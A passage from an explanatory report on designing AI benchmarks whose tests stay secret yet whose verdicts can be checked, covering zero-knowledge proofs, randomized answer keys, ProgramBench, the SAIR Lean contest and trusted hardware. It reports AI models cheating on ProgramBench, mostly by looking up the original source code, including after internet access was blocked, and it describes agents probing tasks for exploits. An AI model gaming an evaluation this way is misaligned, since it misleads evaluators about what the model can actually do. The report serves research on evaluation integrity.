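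To close this gap, the provider would have to prove that the model's own computation produced the answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites two systems that do this for language models, zkLLM and zkGPT. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the time and memory they need depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text. Proving that the tests were not in the training data would be even harder. A direct proof has to cover every step of training, and *zkLLMPoT* considers that impractical for large models.

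Proving that a problem has no solution is also difficult. A provider can prove that a formula is satisfiable by encoding one set of values that satisfies it, but a proof that no values work can be enormous. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) tested an earlier system on 510 such proofs. That system certified 220 and ran out of its 32 GB of memory on the other 290.

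### Proving that code passed its tests

For a code benchmark, the test owner would have to make the proof, because the hidden tests must stay secret. Before receiving any programs, the owner would publish a hash of the tests. For each program, the proof would show that the owner has tests with that hash and that the program gives the right output on all of them. Readers would know that every model was scored on the same tests and that nobody had changed a verdict.

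The equations would have to describe the program's whole run, not just its answer. A processor carries out roughly a billion instructions per second, so a program with 100 one-second tests would need equations for about 100 billion instructions. The time limit would also have to limit the number of instructions instead of seconds, because the proof can't measure how long a real machine took.

A proof like this would not show that the tests are fair. The hash commits the benchmark to its tests even if they are faulty, so the benchmark would still need the kind of audit that critics of secret tests ask for.

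The alternative is to prove that a secret system meets a public specification. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes the first method for doing this and reports that a working version is practical. The proof needs a complete specification instead of hidden tests, and the paper leaves open how much that specification reveals about the system.

### Publishing a benchmark without the true answers

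In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2025) propose a method that doesn't use cryptography. They give each question several correct answers and publish only one of them, chosen at random. For example, a question could ask the model to calculate 3 × 6 and then add either 0 or 1. Both 18 and 19 are correct, but the published key contains only one.

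On questions like this, a perfect model scores about 50%. If a model scores 60% on 500 of them, it has almost certainly seen the key, because chance would rarely take it above 55%. The method both limits contamination and reveals it, and anyone can calculate the scores. It is less suitable for code, where a program has to pass many tests. With ten such tests, a correct program that chose at random between valid outputs would match the whole key about once in 1,024 tries.

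### ProgramBench: a rule that models can query

*ProgramBench* tests whether a model can copy a program that it can run but not read. The model can find out how the program should behave by running it, so only the choice of tests is secret. Yang and colleagues built 200 tasks from open-source projects, ranging from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The model works without internet access and can write its copy in any programming language.

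An AI agent that could read the original source code wrote most of the tests, and it kept adding more to reach lines that earlier tests had missed. Yang and colleagues discarded tests that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests.

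None of the nine models fully solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, at an average cost of $3.81 per task. A full solution must pass every test, which is hard even for a nearly correct copy. If a copy has an independent 1% chance of failing each of 770 tests, it will pass them all about once in 2,300 tries, but it will almost always pass at least 95% of them.

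The tests only run the finished program, so they can't depend on a particular function name, as some tests in SWE-bench do. Yang and colleagues also argue that every tested behaviour is discoverable, since the model can run the same commands on the original program. Their audit found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. But some behaviours can still be very hard to find. A documented option may treat one unusual value differently, which the test-writing agent could see in the source code but the model would have to guess. Yang and colleagues regard such cases as part of the difficulty.

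Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* raises further objections to the original tests and environments, including duplicate tests and opportunities to cheat. Duplicates distort partial scores. If 300 of 770 tests checked the help text, a program that only printed help would score 39%. Vetto's version has 50 tasks. The tests for each task come from up to 15 separate attempts by five models, and a later step merges tests that check the same behaviour. Other agents then try to exploit the task, and people make the final decision. Vetto is promoting its own benchmark, so its criticism needs independent confirmation.

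When Yang and colleagues tested four models with internet access, a panel of nine model judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of those three models' tasks, so Yang and colleagues decided to block the internet instead of relying on detection. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team has since reported cheating even with the internet blocked.

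### The SAIR contest: a proof with every answer

SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* uses an oracle with no hidden data. Each problem gives two algebraic laws about an operation ◇ that combines two elements into one, and asks whether the first law implies the second for every such operation. For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because the first law holds for every y, including x. The reverse is false. If the elements are 0 and 1 and ◇ returns the larger, then x = x ◇ x always holds, but x = x ◇ y fails because 0 ◇ 1 is 1.

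In the contest's first stage, models answered yes or no. Random guessing would get about half of a balanced set right, and the answers for 4,694 simple laws are already public. In the second stage, contestants submit a program that must support each answer with a certificate, either a proof or a counterexample, written for the proof checker Lean. The judge supplies the statement to be proved, so a program can't earn credit by proving something easier. Contestants can run the same judge on their own computers, and SAIR states that the verdicts will match the official ones.

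A contestant's program can also call the judge during the official run, read the error message and try again, for up to an hour per problem in one version of the contest. This feedback does no harm because the judge contains nothing secret that could leak, and an accepted proof is valid no matter how many attempts it took. With hidden tests, this much feedback would invite overfitting. In one of SAIR's examples, a model found an accepted proof on its fourth try, after 77 seconds.

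The final problems stay secret until the evaluation so that contestants can't prepare certificates in advance. The public has to trust SAIR Foundation to choose the problems fairly, but anyone with the problems and the submitted certificates could check every verdict. The same approach would work for code with a complete specification, but in *VeriContest* even GPT-5.5 was far worse at writing proofs than at writing programs.

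### Which designs can handle many verdicts

| Design | What stays hidden | Who must be trusted | Cost of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Tests and weights | Chip maker, cloud company | 1–18% more time than an ordinary run |
| Encrypted computation (EzPC) | Tests and weights, but not the architecture | Both parties, to follow the protocol | 232–1,461 times an ordinary run |
| P4Bench | Answers | Model provider, about who found the answer | Milliseconds to check a typical proof, plus the time to make it |
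| ProgramBench | Tests and original source code | Whoever wrote and ran the tests | A median of 770 tests |
| SAIR contest | Final problems, until the evaluation | Lean, and whoever chose the problems | One run of the proof checker |

Encrypted computation is too slow for high volumes. Amazon used 1.9 million sandboxes for grading in two weeks. At the speed Llama runs in EzPC, a pair of machines would take 270 days to produce a one-word answer for each. Checking the same number of proofs, at 8 milliseconds per proof, would take about four hours, not counting the time to generate them.

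Of the designs that hide both tests and weights, only trusted hardware is fast enough. Trask and colleagues found that the human work of legal agreements and code review now delays evaluations more than computing does. If the parties reuse the same agreement and software, they can spread this work over many verdicts. The pilot ran a small model on a single graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the groups of machines that the largest models need.

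Trusted hardware is useful when the tests belong to someone other than the model's owner, such as a government institute or a company that sells training tasks. Most high-volume grading doesn't need it. When a laboratory trains its own model on its own tests, an ordinary sandbox is enough to keep the tests from the model.
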